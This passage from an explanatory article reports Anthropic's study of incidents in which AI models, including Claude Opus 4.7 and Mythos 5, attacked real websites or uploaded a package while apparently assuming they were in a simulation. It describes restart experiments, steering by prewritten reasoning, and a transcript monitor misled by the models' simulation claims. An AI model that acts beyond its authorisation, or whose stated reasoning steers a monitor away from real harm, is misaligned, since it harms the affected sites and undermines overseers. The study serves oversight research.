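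The belief did have some effect, though. When the investigators added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools for reading the network's internal activity gave weak hints that the model had doubts beyond those it wrote down, but these tools can produce false explanations.

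In the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely, the reasoning was a better guide to behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise. Its reasoning suggested that evidence about authorisation would affect its behaviour more than evidence that the site was real, and the restarts confirmed this. The model acted against the site in about 69 per cent of unedited restarts. Adding a registration record for a real business hardly changed that rate, while adding a banner prohibiting access reduced it to about 23 per cent.

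An internal research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When the investigators restarted it from that point, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs. They then wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model stopped every time, and when they wrote that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. The written reasoning clearly affected what the model did next, though its original decision to stop may have been due to chance.

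Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Atrey's group recommends using saliency maps to suggest explanations, which researchers then test by changing something, and Anthropic's September findings support using written reasoning the same way. The restarts can't reproduce the original conditions exactly, but they don't rely on the model's description of itself.

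An automated monitor has less opportunity to run such tests, and Anthropic found that the reasoning could mislead it too. One monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation and judged that nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

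Removing the reasoning everywhere would have caused a different failure, since the monitor probably caught the internal research model's attack only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. The actions and their results triggered no alarm. It might be safer to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm, although this would also produce more false alarms.
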